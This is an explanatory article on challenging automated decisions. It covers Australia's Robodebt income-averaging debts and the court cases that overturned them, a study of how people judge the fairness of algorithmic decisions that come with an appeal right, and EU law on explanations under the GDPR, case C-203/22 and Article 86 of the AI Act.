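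### Robodebt: when the rule itself was wrong

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

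Benefits depended on how much a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total that each employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Unless the person supplied better information, the welfare department spread that total evenly:

averaged fortnightly income = total earnings ÷ days in the employment period × 14

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives $400 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. While on benefits, she correctly reports no earnings. The formula averages her income over the year, to $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the department will conclude that she was entitled to only $200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe $2,600.

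For years before Robodebt, the department used mismatches between its records and the tax office's only to pick about 20,000 files a year for staff to check. Staff contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to prove that they did not owe money.

The department's first letters gave people the employer's name and their total earnings and told them to respond online. The department deliberately left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would use the website. It did not warn them that it would average the total. Some people confirmed the total because it was correct for the year, and the department then used their answer to raise a debt. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

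Many people never replied to the department's letters, which were about benefits from years before and often went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

People who wanted to contest a debt needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. Some paid money they did not owe because they couldn't prove the debt was wrong.

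Asking the department to reconsider rarely helped. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) reports that only 1.1% of debts received a formal internal review. Staff often refused to reconsider a debt until they saw payslips or bank statements, and many reviewers averaged the income again.

Some recipients then appealed to a tribunal, which set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department followed the tribunal's orders in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that the argument had worked.

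Deanna Amato's case shows what it took to get one debt corrected. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), she earned $24,811 from a café in the 2011–12 financial year. The formula averaged this over the year's 366 days, which gave $949.05 a fortnight. But she had moved from full-time to casual work when she began studying in February, and her income while on benefits was only about a quarter of the averaged amount.

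| Date | What happened | Alleged debt, before penalties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | The department averaged her income | $2,924.28 |
| March 2019 | After she phoned, an officer corrected the date her benefits began but kept the averaging | $2,504.42 |
| August 2019 | After she sued, the department used records from her employer and bank | $1.48 |

Amato had moved house, and learned of the debt only in January 2019, when her accountant told her the government had taken her tax refund of $1,709.87. In March the department sent her a schedule showing the calculation, and in April she agreed to a payment plan. By then she had received a fuller explanation than most recipients, but the department wrote to her employer only after she sued with the help of free lawyers. The employer replied within a week, and the department dropped the debt because the records showed it had underpaid her by more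 than $480.

An earlier test case had nearly ended without a ruling. Within a week of Madeleine Masterton's claim reaching the court, the department cut her debt from $3,725.04 to $602.87. It later accepted the income she had originally declared, which reduced the debt to zero, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Clearing one person's debt could therefore leave the rule in place for everyone else.

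Amato's case reached a result in November 2019, when the court declared, with the government's agreement, that the department had not had enough information to conclude that she owed a debt. Days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. A class action followed, and in 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel debts based on averaging, whether or not people had contested them. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

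If the first letter had explained the averaging, anyone whose hours had varied could have seen the flaw. But people also needed someone with the power to reject the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a clear path to review and access to the rules for independent experts. It also recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and, unless the law expressly allows otherwise, pausing debt recovery while someone is disputing the debt.

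### Whether a right to appeal makes a decision seem fair

People may value a right to appeal even if they never use it. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an online experiment with 267 participants. Participants read about a fictional process for approving loans, with or without explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. The loan was for a holiday in some cases and a home in others.

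Explanations raised participants' ratings of informational fairness (the information people receive), while the right to contest raised their ratings of procedural fairness (how the organisation reaches its decision). Neither human oversight nor the size of the stakes had a detectable effect on either rating. Participants who rated either kind of fairness higher also tended to find the process fairer overall.

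Even with an appeal process, some participants gave low ratings for having a voice and being able to influence the outcome. Further analysis suggested that human oversight could make a process seem less consistent and more biased. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which none of the appeal designs tested made decisions seem fairer, so the benefit of an appeal may depend on how people expect it to work.

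Nobody in the experiment contested a decision, so the results can't show whether explanations lead to more or better appeals. Perceived fairness is also a risky target for an organisation that makes mistakes, because fewer people will challenge a wrong decision if a well-worded notice persuades them it was fair.

### European rights to an explanation

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

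In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her personal data had been used and how. A complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

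The court added that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which reveals an error in the data only by chance. The ruling's requirement to make clear which data were used is therefore more useful to someone who wants to contest a decision.

The GDPR right to contest applies only when a decision is based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output, if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the decision significantly affects someone. The list includes credit scoring, hiring, education and access to public benefits. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not itself give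 them a right of appeal.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on the same category of systems, so anyone relying on it should check the date in the Act's current text.

Even then, Article 86 of the EU AI Act might not cover a European scheme like Robodebt. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and the Australian department's formula was a rule of this kind, a division followed by a multiplication.
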